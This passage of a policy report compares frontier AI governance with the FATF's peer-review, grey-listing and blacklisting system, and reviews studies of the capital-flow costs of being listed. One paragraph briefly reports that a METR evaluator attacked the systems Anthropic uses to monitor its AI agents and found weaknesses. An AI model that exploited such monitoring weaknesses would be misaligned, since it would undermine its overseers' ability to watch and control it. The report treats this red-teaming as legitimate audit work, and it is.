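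Other comparisons of countries pay less attention to frontier safety. The OECD (2026) launched its OECD.AI Index in February to track how well its members follow its recommendation on AI. The index combines 28 indicators across five policy areas: research investment, the wider conditions for AI, regulation and policy, skills, and international cooperation. The OECD estimates missing values. A country could raise its score by funding research and training workers without supervising any frontier developers. The OECD updates the index every year and says it is "not intended as a country ranking". It presented the method and results to its working party on AI governance five times, which suggests that governments will accept comparison on AI policy when the stakes are low.

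The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) covers 135 countries and focuses on human rights. Its regional researchers gathered more than 68,000 data points in local languages. Where a country had an active policy framework, they found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases. The index does not assess companies or individual AI systems, so it can show that a government has acted but not whether a developer's models became safer.

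*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) scores seven countries and the EU using only their official documents. It ties each score to a specific provision, which would help a government challenge a rating it thought unfair. It also judges all of a country's AI policies together instead of only its best-known law. This matters most for the United States, which has no comprehensive federal AI statute and leaves many binding rules to the states.

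Assessors would also have to be careful about counting institutions, because a country could look well prepared on that measure without requiring its developers to run any tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identifies 23 provisions that set up safety institutes, testing toolkits and similar arrangements without requiring anyone to use them.

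### Evidence from inside the companies

Audits of developers could supply information that public documents lack. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require them. California and New York already imposed safety and reporting duties on large developers but did not require outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois audit is annual and applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The requirement starts in January 2028, and violations of the law carry penalties of up to $1 million for the first and up to $3 million for later ones.

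The auditors will check whether a company follows its own published safety framework, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). A company that promises little could therefore pass easily. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes this kind of compliance check from an adequacy review, which judges whether the framework and its application are good enough to control the risks. Norvane's assessors would need both to find out whether the developer ran the tests it promised and whether those tests were worth running.

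*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that do both jobs and cover the whole company, including its security and internal use of AI. It defines four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out significant deception. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible. A peer review could print the assurance level beside each rating, so readers would know whether a rating of "substantial" was based on the company's claims or on the auditor's own tests.

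Auditors have begun to work inside developers' offices. In March 2026 one employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several unknown weaknesses. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. But they couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

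Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting them. Because these commitments are voluntary, peer reviewers would give Norvane little credit for a similar promise by its developer unless Norvane's regulator could act if the company broke it.

### Assessors, secrets and short-lived results

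Few people outside the developers can audit frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues recommend a programme to accredit auditors, teams drawn from several organisations, and a government-backed body that could strike off bad auditors. Draft laws in Nigeria and Kenya would have regulators accredit AI auditors, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Accreditation doesn't create expertise, though, and many of the best candidates will have worked for the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditing organisations.

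Peer review could reduce the shortage by dividing the work. Auditors would examine the company, while officials from other governments would examine the regulator and the quality of the audits. In Norvane, the officials would ask who chose the auditor, what the developer refused to show and what the regulator did about the findings. Answering most of these questions takes experience in supervision more than knowledge of how to train a model.

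This division would also protect trade secrets, because foreign officials would see the auditor's conclusions but not the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest further safeguards for auditors on site, such as vetting and supervising them and limiting what they can take away. The developer could remove sensitive details from the public report, but the auditor would say whether the cuts affected the conclusions. However, assessors would depend on the auditor and the national regulator, and a regulator may be reluctant to embarrass the country's only frontier developer. Letting assessors choose which records the auditor samples would make it harder to hide a problem.

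State secrets are a harder problem. A peer review could leave out military systems, as Trager and colleagues do in their certification plan, but the same company may serve both the army and the public. The United States and China are also unlikely to let each other's officials near their leading developers. Both might accept assessors from third countries. Otherwise, the two governments would probably have to settle for little assurance, and this should be disclosed in the published ratings.

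Test results also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks if the model or the software around it changes. A country report that took as long as the FATF's would describe models that developers had already replaced. Even a fresh result may be a poor guide. In the OECD's *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, Lee Tiedrich cites the International AI Safety Report's finding that tests often fail to predict AI's real-world performance.

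Governments are best rated on arrangements that change slowly. Norvane's assessors could ask whether the regulator learns of major changes to a model, has the model retested and can stop its release. Those arrangements may stay much the same for years while the models change every few months. Test results would go into the auditors' quarterly reports, each with an expiry date and a list of changes that would invalidate it. A serious incident would trigger an extra review of the country.

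### Which countries to review

Most countries have no frontier developer to supervise, and a full review of Tarvia would take up scarce assessors' time and reveal very little. The obvious solution is to review only countries that host a leading developer or enough compute to train a frontier model. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if it is at most a year behind the best. The United States and China would both qualify, since Prabhakar and colleagues cite independent assessments from mid-2026 that put the leading Chinese systems three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones. The compute criterion would add countries where foreign developers rent data centres or where a thief could run a stolen model.

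A short list of countries would make frequent reviews practical. If ten countries qualified and each needed five assessors, reviewing them all every year would take only 50 assessors.

Reviewing only ten countries would also make the process less of a peer review. If the other countries assessed them without being reviewed themselves, the ten might reasonably complain that their critics had nothing to lose. Letting only the ten serve as assessors would give them an even stronger incentive to be lenient than FATF members already have.

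A lighter review for everyone else would partly solve this. Tarvia could still show that its hospitals and banks report AI incidents, that an official passes on warnings from abroad, and that the government knows of any large data centre on its territory. Tarvia would move to a full review if a frontier developer arrived or a data centre passed the size limit. Because a government might not report either change, the reviewing body would also need to check chip sales and electricity connections.

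## Placing countries on a list and taking them off

Until 2000, a poor FATF review led to little more than criticism from fellow members, and the FATF did not review other countries. In February 2000 it published a procedure for judging non-members, and in June it named 15 of them as "non-cooperative". It has since replaced that blacklist with two lists and a much longer procedure for adding and removing countries.

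### The blacklist of 2000-2006

The FATF wanted every financial centre, including non-members, to adopt its standards. According to FATF's *About the Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories NCCT Initiative*, officials from member governments formed four regional groups, and the FATF chose which countries to review based on its members' experience with them. Each group compared a country's laws with 25 criteria, which covered weak financial supervision, company rules that hid owners, refusal to help foreign investigators, and a lack of staff or money. Before the plenary adopted the report, the country could comment on a draft and argue its case in person.

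The FATF examined 47 countries and territories and listed 23 of them, 15 in 2000 and eight in 2001. The Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama passed enough new laws to come off the list after a year. Others took much longer, and the FATF called on its members to apply countermeasures against Nauru, Ukraine and Myanmar. Nauru stayed on the list until October 2005 and Myanmar, the last country to leave, until October 2006. Countermeasures evidently didn't guarantee quick reform, though the FATF used them only where a listing alone had failed.

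When the list was empty, the FATF called the process "very successful", according to BFSB's *FATF Plenary* (2006), a notice from a Bahamian financial-industry group. All 23 countries that had been listed had reformed enough to satisfy the FATF, but several later fell short again, in part because the standards had become stricter. In October 2023, the Cayman Islands left a FATF list for the second time and Panama for the third. Nigeria left for the third time in October 2025. Myanmar has been on the current blacklist since October 2022.

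The FATF reviewed no new countries for the old list after 2001. The countries it reviewed had not agreed to the 25 criteria, and FATF members did not have to meet them. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, to which most of the listed countries belonged, objected to judging countries without their consent. They preferred to add money laundering to their own assessments, which treated all countries alike, and the FATF suspended its campaign as they began doing this. The label "non-cooperative" was also misleading, because some of the listed governments were willing to act but lacked the staff and money to catch sophisticated criminals.

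The FATF was publicly naming countries again by early 2009, and the G20 encouraged it to make its process more analytical. The system that followed addresses the main complaints. Members can now be listed too, as Türkiye was from 2021 to 2024 and South Africa from 2023 to 2025. The FATF judges all countries against the same Recommendations, and it puts governments that agree to reform on a different list from those that do not.

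### What triggers a referral

A committee of the FATF, the International Co-operation Review Group, manages the process. The FATF's Procedures, in their October 2024 version, tell the plenary to refer a country to this group if its evaluation produces any one of four results:

- failing ratings (partially compliant or non-compliant) on at least 15 of the 40 Recommendations
- failing ratings on at least three of the six core Recommendations
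- low or moderate effectiveness on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, with at least two of them low
- low effectiveness on at least six outcomes

Much of the world meets these thresholds, although they sound extreme. In the FATF's previous round, countries that belonged only to a regional body passed an average of 14% of the 11 outcomes, so they typically failed nine or ten. An average country outside the FATF would need only two low ratings to qualify for referral. FATF members failed about six outcomes on average, so most fell well short of the threshold. When the FATF revised its rules in 2022, it rejected a proposal to lower the threshold, a change that might have put some major economies on the list.

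A country can also come under review without a bad evaluation. Any member of the FATF or a regional body may nominate another country if it has direct knowledge of a serious problem, such as a repeated failure to help foreign investigators or the repeal of an important law. The nominator must submit evidence, and the country can reply. If the plenary accepts the nomination, the country skips the usual year of observation. A country that stays outside the network or delays publication of its evaluation also faces review.

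### The 2024 priorities

Before grey-listing a referred country, the FATF also considers how much it matters to international finance. Since October 2024 it has given priority to three groups: its own members, high-income countries with more than two banks, and countries with more than $10 billion in broad money, which is roughly the cash and bank deposits in an economy. The rest go into a pool, which the FATF checks for new risks at each plenary. It can begin an active review of a country in the pool at any time, but otherwise the country's own evaluating body follows its progress.

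Suppose Tarvia has $14 billion in broad money and its poorer neighbour has $6 billion. Both fail ten outcomes, and the neighbour's ratings are slightly worse. Tarvia goes into active review and may be grey-listed, while the neighbour goes into the pool. If Tarvia is listed, a bank that checks only the list would conclude that the neighbour is safer. The bank could find the neighbour's worse ratings in its evaluation report, but that takes much longer to read than the list.

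The FATF made this trade-off on purpose. FATF (2024) forecast that the changes could halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the current round. The changes also make concessions to countries that the United Nations classes as least developed. The FATF can leave such a country in the pool even if it has more than $10 billion in broad money, and if the country does go into active review, it normally gets two years of observation instead of one.

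The FATF has described this concession in two ways that would lead to different results. According to its announcement, a least developed country escapes priority unless the FATF agrees that it poses a significant risk. Because the FATF works by consensus, one friendly government could then keep a large but poor country out of active review. Under the Procedures, a least developed country goes into the pool only if the review group reaches consensus that it does *not* pose a significant risk, so one hostile government could keep it in active review.

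The forecast is still untested. The FATF adopted the first reports of the new round in October 2025, so the first observation periods ended only in October 2026. Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen, all least developed countries, were grey-listed in earlier rounds and remain on the list.

### From observation to removal

A country has a one-year observation period to fix the problems before the FATF publicly lists it. A Joint Group, a team of officials responsible for one region, then examines what the country has done. It rates each action in the country's roadmap as fully, largely, partly or not addressed. If the country has fully or largely addressed every action, it leaves the process without appearing on the grey list.

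Otherwise, the Joint Group turns the unfinished work into an action plan with a deadline for each item, and the FATF asks the government for a high-level political commitment to it. Once the plenary adopts the plan, the FATF adds the country to the grey list. A government has good reason to commit, because if it refuses, the FATF publishes a separate statement calling for stricter checks on customers from that country.

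In the four cases from 2026, the country was listed 17 to 20 months after its evaluation was adopted, going by the dates in FATF (2026). By then, Kuwait had made significant progress on the vast majority of its recommended actions, so its plan contains only three items, while the plans for Bosnia and Herzegovina and for Iraq contain nine each.

A listed country normally reports at every second plenary, or about every eight months. If it misses the deadlines for most of its actions, it has to report at every plenary, three times a year. A country that is ahead of schedule can ask to report sooner. Kuwait and Papua New Guinea, both listed in February 2026, chose to wait rather than report in June.

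About a year after the commitment, the review group considers whether the country has made enough progress. It may decide that progress is insufficient if most of the actions are overdue or the government has stopped cooperating. The FATF can then call on its members to advise banks to apply stricter checks and, if that fails, call for countermeasures. But the group doesn't have to reach that conclusion. Every deadline in Cameroon's and Haiti's plans has passed with work unfinished, yet both countries remain on the grey list.

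The stage of the process determines whether consensus is needed to adopt a decision or to overturn it. If a Joint Group agrees that a country has failed to make progress, or that it should come off the list, its proposal stands unless the whole plenary agrees to change it. A country therefore can't overturn the finding with the help of one ally. If the Joint Group is divided and neither the review group nor the plenary can agree, the country's status doesn't change. Public statements need the plenary's consensus, though, which gives individual members more power over which countries the FATF names.

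To leave the list, a country must first complete its plan. At least five people who have followed the case then visit, normally for two days. They meet a minister, officials and private firms to check that the reforms are in place and that the government intends to continue them. If their report is favourable, the plenary removes the country at its next meeting. The visit is much shorter than a full evaluation visit because the team checks only the items in the plan. Weaknesses outside the plan are left until the next evaluation.

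### Monaco, from evaluation to exit

Monaco went through the main steps under the previous round's rules. MONEYVAL published its evaluation in January 2023. Monaco had time to act on the findings but did not do enough. In June 2024 it made its political commitment, and the FATF put it on the grey list.

Its action plan covered six areas, which suited a small country where many wealthy foreigners keep their money. Monaco had to:

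- understand the risk from income tax fraud committed abroad
- ask other countries more often to find and seize criminal assets
- punish businesses that broke the rules on customer checks and company ownership
- finish staffing its financial intelligence unit and improve the reports it receives
- give judges and prosecutors more resources and impose penalties that deter launderers
- seize more property in suspected criminal cases

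Most of these items required Monaco to enforce its laws, and some required an increase in activity that assessors could count. None required Monaco to show that criminals were laundering less money there.

In June 2026 the plenary made an initial decision that Monaco had substantially completed the plan and should receive a visit. Monaco stayed on the list while the team checked its work (NEWS.MC (2026), *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?*). The FATF removed it on 30 October (Brodie (2026), *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality*). Monaco had been on the list for two years and four months, and its evaluation had come out nearly four years earlier.

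### The lists after October 2026

The FATF changed the grey list at all three plenaries in 2026.

| Plenary | Added | Removed | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Kuwait, Papua New Guinea | None | 22 |
| June | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iraq | Algeria, Namibia | 22 |
| October | None | Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Monaco | 18 |

The six countries that left had spent between 20 months (Algeria) and four years (the Democratic Republic of the Congo) on the list. Several of the 18 that remain have been there much longer.

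| Year of commitment to an action plan | Countries and territories still on the grey list |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Syria, Yemen |
| 2021 | Haiti, South Sudan |
| 2023 | Cameroon, Vietnam |
| 2024 | Angola, Kenya, Lebanon, Venezuela |
| 2025 | Bolivia, British Virgin Islands, Laos, Nepal |
| 2026 | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iraq, Kuwait, Papua New Guinea |

A country can remain on the list because the last step, a visit by an FATF team, is unsafe. In 2014 the FATF decided that Syria and Yemen had substantially completed their original plans, but their civil wars made a visit too dangerous. The Procedures require the team to go in person, so neither country could leave the list. The Democratic Republic of the Congo risked a shorter delay in 2026, when the FATF warned that a public health emergency might make its visit unsafe, but the country came off the list in October.

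Vietnam is the country closest to a harsher listing. It made its commitment in June 2023, and in October 2026 the FATF expressed significant concern about its pace. If Vietnam hasn't made tangible improvements by the next plenary, the FATF will consider next steps, according to FIN-FSA's *FATF Plenary and Working Group Meetings 2026* (2026). Under the Procedures, the next step would be to call for stricter checks, putting Vietnam on the blacklist at the same level as Myanmar.

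The blacklist did not change during the year. It has two levels of penalty, with stricter checks for Myanmar and countermeasures for North Korea and Iran, so a country can move up through three stages, counting the grey list. In October the FATF also pressed Myanmar to deal with the large scam operations based there, and asked governments to make sure the extra checks don't hold up humanitarian aid or money that workers send home.

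### Whether listing speeds up legislation

The best-known evidence on the effects of listing comes from *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022), by the political scientist Julia Morse. Morse found that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime in the way the FATF requires sooner than unlisted countries did, and attributes the difference to pressure from foreign and domestic banks.

This is better evidence than the FATF's own record of countries that left the list, because it includes countries that never faced a listing. But the FATF doesn't choose countries at random. A listed country has more gaps in its laws than most, so it has more room to improve, and it receives a detailed plan and often technical help along with the bad publicity. Some of the faster legislation may be due to the help.

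A simple comparison of listed and unlisted countries can also err in the opposite direction, by understating how much the threat of listing achieves. A government that passes new laws during its observation year may escape the list, and its reforms would then count as those of an unlisted country. Kuwait's progress before February 2026 suggests that the threat can have a large effect, although that progress wasn't enough to keep Kuwait off the list.

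Terrorist-financing laws are also among the easier things to change. A parliament can pass one in a few weeks, and an outsider can read it to see whether it meets the standard. Under most current action plans, countries instead have to investigate and prosecute more money laundering, which depends on trained police, willing prosecutors and working courts. Morse's finding is good reason to expect new laws after a listing, but much weaker evidence of how quickly a country like Haiti can enforce them.

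### Choices for an AI list

An international body for AI safety would have to decide how bad a country's ratings must be before it acts. Automatic thresholds protect a government from rivals who want to single it out, but they also let a government do just enough to avoid referral. The imaginary country of Norvane, which has one frontier developer, failed two of its four legal ratings, or 50%. The FATF's first threshold is 15 out of 40, or 37.5%, so a body that used the same proportion would refer Norvane for review. If Norvane then passed a law on protecting model weights, it would fail only one legal rating, or 25%, and fall below that threshold. Norvane also failed two of its three ratings for results, or 67%, but this would not trigger a referral because the FATF's equivalent threshold is nine out of 11, or 82%. Norvane would therefore avoid review even though its developer had concealed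 12 of 14 incidents.

One solution is to treat a few results as critical, so that a low rating on any one of them leads to referral. The FATF does something similar with its six core Recommendations, but only when rating a country's laws. An AI body could do this for incident reporting and the security of model weights, where one failure could cause harm abroad.

The body would also need a faster procedure for emergencies. If it took 17 to 20 months from evaluation to listing, as the FATF did in 2026, Norvane's developer could release several generations of models in the meantime. The FATF's nomination procedure lets a member raise a specific failure with evidence and skips the observation period. An AI body could use a similar procedure after a serious incident to review the regulator's response within weeks. For ordinary weaknesses, it could set the observation period according to the task,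 perhaps allowing three months to issue a regulation and a year to hire and train inspectors.

A good reason to keep two lists is to encourage countries to cooperate. If Norvane agreed to let auditors compare its developer's logs with the regulator's files, it should be better off than a country that refused all access. With a single list, both would carry the same label and Norvane would gain little by cooperating. But the distinction matters only if companies and governments treat countries on the two lists differently. The FATF's experience with banks suggests that even a mild label can have harsh effects.

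Exit terms are harder to write for AI than for money laundering, because the technology may change before a country completes its plan. The FATF keeps the target fixed for countries under observation by judging them with the assessment method in force when the period began. This is fair and gives a government a reason to start work. But with AI, Norvane might finish a two-year plan and find that its tests no longer cover the most dangerous abilities of its developer's newest model. The body could fix the duties in the plan, such as testing every major model before release, and let the test methods change.

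Each item would also need evidence that a visiting team could check. If an item were just "improve incident reporting", Norvane and the body could disagree about whether Norvane had done enough. A better item would require an independent auditor to find, for two consecutive quarters, that every reportable incident in the developer's logs is also in the regulator's files. A visiting team could not establish that in two days of meetings with ministers, so most of the checking would have to happen before the visit. The body should also accept other proof when a visit is impossible. Otherwise a country could complete its action plan and still stay on the list because no team can visit, as happened with Syria and Yemen.

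## What a listing costs a country

A grey-listing costs a country money only when foreign regulators, banks or investors react to it. Most studies find that less foreign money arrives after a listing, but their estimates of how much less differ widely.

### What regulators tell banks

National regulators pass on the new lists after each plenary, with instructions that range from suggestions to legal duties. In the United States, FinCEN only tells banks to consider the FATF's stance when they review their policies. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026) encourages firms to consider a listing in their risk assessments, but notes that the FATF does not call for extra checks on grey-listed countries. Many banks still apply extra checks to those countries.

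Since 30 June 2026, Britain has automatically required extra checks only on customers from countries on the FATF's blacklist, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026). Before that, it required them for a wider group of "high risk third countries". Banks must still apply extra checks wherever they judge the risk to be high, and a customer's country can be a reason for that judgement. If British banks go on treating grey-listed countries as strictly as before, fear of fines probably matters more to them than the wording of the rule.

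EU law requires banks and other businesses to apply extra checks to relationships and transactions involving countries on the European Commission's list of high-risk countries outside the EU. The Commission uses the FATF's lists as a baseline and adds countries after its own assessments, according to its *What the EU is doing and why*. As one of the FATF's 40 members, the Commission also helps decide the grey list, which does not itself call for extra checks. Malta's financial intelligence unit (FIAU) also classes every country on the EU list as a "non-reputable jurisdiction", according to its *EU Commission Delegated Acts on High-Risk Third Countries*.

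### Where the EU list differs from the FATF's

The Commission updated its list on 7 December 2026, adding Iraq, Kuwait and Papua New Guinea and removing Algeria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Monaco and Namibia. That left 24 countries and territories, according to a Hungarian news report, Ancsy's *Frissítette a pénzügyi szempontból magas kockázatú, EU-n kívüli országok listáját* (2026). Twenty are on one of the FATF's two lists. The other four are Afghanistan, Russia, Trinidad and Tobago, and Vanuatu.

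Vanuatu left the grey list in June 2018 and Trinidad and Tobago in February 2020, according to Kida and Paetzold's International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021). Because Vanuatu is still on the EU list, European banks must apply extra checks to it more than eight years after it satisfied the FATF. Bulgaria's three years on the grey list never triggered the EU's compulsory checks, because the EU list covers only non-members.

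Even when the lists agree, the EU updates its list later. South Africa left the grey list on 24 October 2025 (GRC Report, *FATF Shifts Risk Designations While High-Risk Jurisdictions Hold Steady*, 2025). Six weeks later, the European Commission adopted *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/83* (2026), which removed South Africa from the EU list and took effect on 29 January 2026.

Politics can lengthen the delay. In April 2024 the European Parliament opposed removing the United Arab Emirates from the EU list, and the Commission did not update the list again until June 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission updates list of high-risk EU countries*. The FATF grey-listed Monaco in June 2024, but EU law did not treat it as high-risk until it joined the EU list in August 2025.

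### Inside the bank

Many banks give each country a risk score and build the scores into the software that screens payments. Banks typically update these scores only when the FATF publishes its lists, according to Lagarda and Verastegui's *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (2026), an Inter-American Development Bank working paper. Before a listing, the software may pass a payment without human review. Afterwards, it stops more payments and sends them to an employee, who may ask for an invoice or the name of a company's owner. The new score can also reduce how much business the bank will do with the country.

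An invented example shows why a bank might then close an account. Tarvia's largest bank sends 100,000 payments a year through a New York bank and pays it $500,000 in fees. Before the listing, the software stops 1% of the payments. Checking each one costs $50, or $50,000 in total, so the account is profitable. After the listing, the software stops 10%, and the checks cost $500,000, as much as the Tarvian bank pays in fees. The New York bank can raise its prices, or close the account and also avoid the risk of a fine. A larger bank that paid $5 million in fees for the same number of payments would still be worth keeping as a customer.

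### The decline in correspondent banking

Correspondent accounts were disappearing for other reasons too. The Financial Stability Board and the central banks' Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures have documented a persistent decline since 2015, with the remaining business concentrated in fewer banks. Lagarda and Verastegui describe grey-listing as a trigger that raises the cost of serving the listed country within this shrinking network.

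Lagarda and Verastegui cite a 2023 study by Maslen that found fewer correspondent relationships after a grey-listing. Their own data on interbank messages are consistent with that finding. After a listing, a country received payments from a narrower range of foreign counterparties, and the range recovered only partly around the time the country left the list. They treat this as a descriptive check on their explanation, and the data don't measure how many accounts banks closed.

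To find the part due to listing, a researcher would have to compare each listed country with similar unlisted ones. Suppose Tarvia's banks had 30 correspondent accounts and lost nine in the two years after the listing, while banks in similar unlisted countries lost a fifth of theirs. Tarvia's banks would probably have lost six accounts anyway, so only three closures could reasonably count as an effect of the listing. Existing evidence supports the claim that listings cause some closures, but it is too limited to show what share of the worldwide decline they explain.

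### Seven studies of money flows

Economists have more often measured how listing affects flows of money. Kida and Paetzold summarise the main earlier work. Kudrle (2009) and Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2016) found weak or inconsistent effects, and Farias and de Almeida (2014) found a small one. Morse (2019), in an article that preceded *The Bankers' Blacklist*, found a large effect on banking.

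Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, used monthly counts of payments from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. Listed countries received fewer payments but sent about as many as before. This fits better with foreign banks and their customers becoming warier of sending money to listed countries than with closed accounts being the main problem. Closed accounts should have reduced payments in both directions, since a bank uses the same correspondents to send and receive money.

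Collin and colleagues also found that the decline was more likely in payments from countries with weak controls of their own. This is surprising, because banks under strict supervision have more to fear from a mistake. Perhaps banks in weakly supervised countries worry more about losing their own correspondent banks.

| Study | Countries and period | What it measured | Result after listing |
|---|---|---|---|
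| Kudrle | 38 tax havens, 2000-2007 | Each haven's share of offshore banking | Little systematic effect |
| Farias and de Almeida | 36 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 7 of them listed, 2000-2006 | Foreign direct investment | Down by 0.3-0.4% of GDP |
| Balakina and colleagues | 126, 29 of them listed, 2000-2015 | Yearly growth in cross-border bank claims | No consistent effect on inflows, but outflows grew by about 23% a year |
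| Collin and colleagues | All countries on SWIFT, 2004-2014 | Number of payments | 7-10% fewer received, no consistent change in payments sent |
| Morse | 39, 10 of them listed, 2010-2015 | Cross-border bank inflows | Down by 15-16% |
| Kida and Paetzold | 81, 28 of them listed, 2000-2017 | All capital inflows | Down by 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | 86, 45 of them listed, 2000-2024 | Capital, banking and currency flows | Capital and banking inflows down by 1.3-2.6% of quarterly GDP |

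The percentages in the last column aren't directly comparable. A 10% fall in the number of payments could mean a small loss if the missing payments were small. A fall in inflows equal to 7.6% of GDP is much larger than a 7.6% fall in inflows, because a country's inflows are usually much smaller than its GDP.

### How the two newest estimates work

Kida and Paetzold wanted to separate the effect of a listing from the other factors that move capital, such as American interest rates, commodity prices and a country's credit rating. Their equation treats a country's inflows in each quarter as the sum of a listing effect, the effects of these other factors, a fixed amount for that country and an error term. They started with 37 factors, and including squares, changes over time and combinations gave them 2,842 variables, far too many for an ordinary regression.

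They therefore used lasso, a machine-learning method that drops variables that add little to a prediction. They used it to select the variables that best predicted capital inflows and, separately, those that best predicted a listing. They then ran an ordinary regression of inflows on listing, with both sets as controls. Selecting twice matters because a factor that only weakly predicts inflows can still distort the result if it strongly predicts which countries the FATF lists.

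Direct investment fell by 3.0% of quarterly GDP, purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9%, and other inflows, mainly loans and trade credit, by 3.6%. Most of the decline was in private money, since lending by governments and other official bodies, which is part of the last group, fell by only 0.9%.

Lagarda and Verastegui used the same selection method and a more flexible one based on random forests, which can capture effects that don't follow a straight line. They also measured the immediate effect of a listing. They fitted one line to a country's flows in the four quarters before the listing and another to the flows from the listing onwards, then measured the gap between the lines at the listing date. Capital inflows dropped by 1.4% of quarterly GDP and banking inflows by 1.25%.

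Repeating the test 500 times with listing dates moved to other FATF announcement dates produced breaks close to zero, so the breaks at the real dates are unlikely to be due to timing alone. The results for outflows are much weaker. Bank outflows fall by 3.1% of quarterly GDP under one method and rise by 1.1% under another.

### The IMF estimate in dollars

Suppose Tarvia's GDP is $20 billion a year, or $5 billion a quarter. The IMF paper's average would mean $380 million less foreign capital per quarter. The estimate covers seven quarters, from three before the listing to three after it, so the total would be about $2.7 billion.

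| Estimate | Share of quarterly GDP | Tarvia's lost inflows per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Kida and Paetzold, seven-quarter window | 7.6% (range 4.6-10.5%) | $380 million ($230-525 million) |
| Kida and Paetzold, three-quarter window | 4.8% (range 1.5-8.1%) | $240 million ($75-405 million) |
| Lagarda and Verastegui, capital inflows around the listing | 2.3% | $115 million |
| Lagarda and Verastegui, immediate drop in capital inflows | 1.4% | $70 million |

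The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The main one corresponds to a total loss of $1.6 billion to $3.7 billion over seven quarters. A confidence interval describes only the uncertainty about the average, so it doesn't support Kida and Paetzold's statement that most listed countries experience a decline within this range. Tarvia's loss could easily fall outside it, and some countries may lose almost nothing.

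These sums measure lower capital inflows, not lost GDP. If a foreign investor cancels a $50 million factory, Tarvia loses the factory's wages and output but doesn't owe the investor a share of the profits. Lower outflows may also offset some of the fall in inflows. Kida and Paetzold found that in the quarter of a listing, inflows were more than 6% of GDP below normal, but outflows were about 3% lower too. That comparison doesn't control for most other causes.

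A 7.6% fall would still be severe. Only about a quarter of the emerging and developing countries in the IMF's data had larger quarterly declines during the global financial crisis. A shock on that scale could lead a country with few foreign reserves to request an IMF loan.

Lagarda and Verastegui also publish annual figures, which show banking and capital inflows falling by 0.5-0.8% of GDP. These look small because they spread the loss over the whole study period, including years when a country was not on the list. The quarterly figures are a better guide for a government that expects a listing.

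### Why the estimates differ

The FATF lists countries with weak institutions, which also deter investors, and some were already at war or in a financial crisis when they were listed. A simple comparison of financial flows before and after a listing would therefore overstate the losses caused by the listing.

Controlling for these causes enlarged the estimate in Lagarda and Verastegui's study, when it should have shrunk it. Without controls, the fall in capital inflows was statistically insignificant. It was 0.5-0.6% of quarterly GDP with American interest rates included, and reached 2.3-2.6% with the fullest sets of controls. Lagarda and Verastegui argue that earlier studies missed the effect because they controlled for too little. But the pattern also means that the estimate depends on how a researcher builds the model. The immediate drop of 1.4% depends less on those choices and is good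 evidence that a listing has some effect of its own.

Markets may also react before the listing. The evaluation report often comes out more than a year earlier, and bankers can read it. Kida and Paetzold found a surge of money leaving countries a few quarters before the announcement, which suggests that residents expected trouble before foreigners did. A study limited to the quarter of the listing will miss this, while a wider window will also include the effects of unrelated events. Their estimate rose from 4.8% with the narrowest window to 8.2% with the widest, and they can't tell how much of the increase is due to the listing.

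Delays in the EU also make the effect of a listing harder to measure. If European banks tighten their checks only when EU law requires it, part of the effect will appear months after the FATF's decision, and a test for a sudden change at the time of the decision won't detect it.

The cost of a listing also depends on how much a country relies on foreign finance. In the newer study, capital inflows fell by 2.5% of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing countries and by 1.2% in advanced economies, though the latter fall was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The fall was also somewhat larger in countries that trade more or have fewer restrictions on capital. These characteristics measure reliance on foreign banks only indirectly, but the results fit the explanation that a listing hurts most where foreign banks are hardest to replace. An average across economies like Iceland's and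 Tarvia's will understate the cost to Tarvia.

Researchers have also studied different lists. Kida and Paetzold group the countries that the FATF named as "non-cooperative" in 2000-2006 with those on the later grey list, although the first label was harsher. Kudrle studied only the older list and measured each haven's share of all offshore banking. The FATF named many havens at once, so their shares could have stayed much the same even if they all lost business.

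Finally, official statistics miss some of the money. Kida and Paetzold found a slight rise in unexplained flows around listings, a sign that some money moved to informal channels, though the rise was too small to explain the whole decline. The newer study's currency data leave out money-transfer firms and stablecoins, which are crypto tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar. If Tarvia's importers start paying their suppliers in stablecoins, the measured loss will exceed the real one, and the authorities will have more trouble monitoring the payments.

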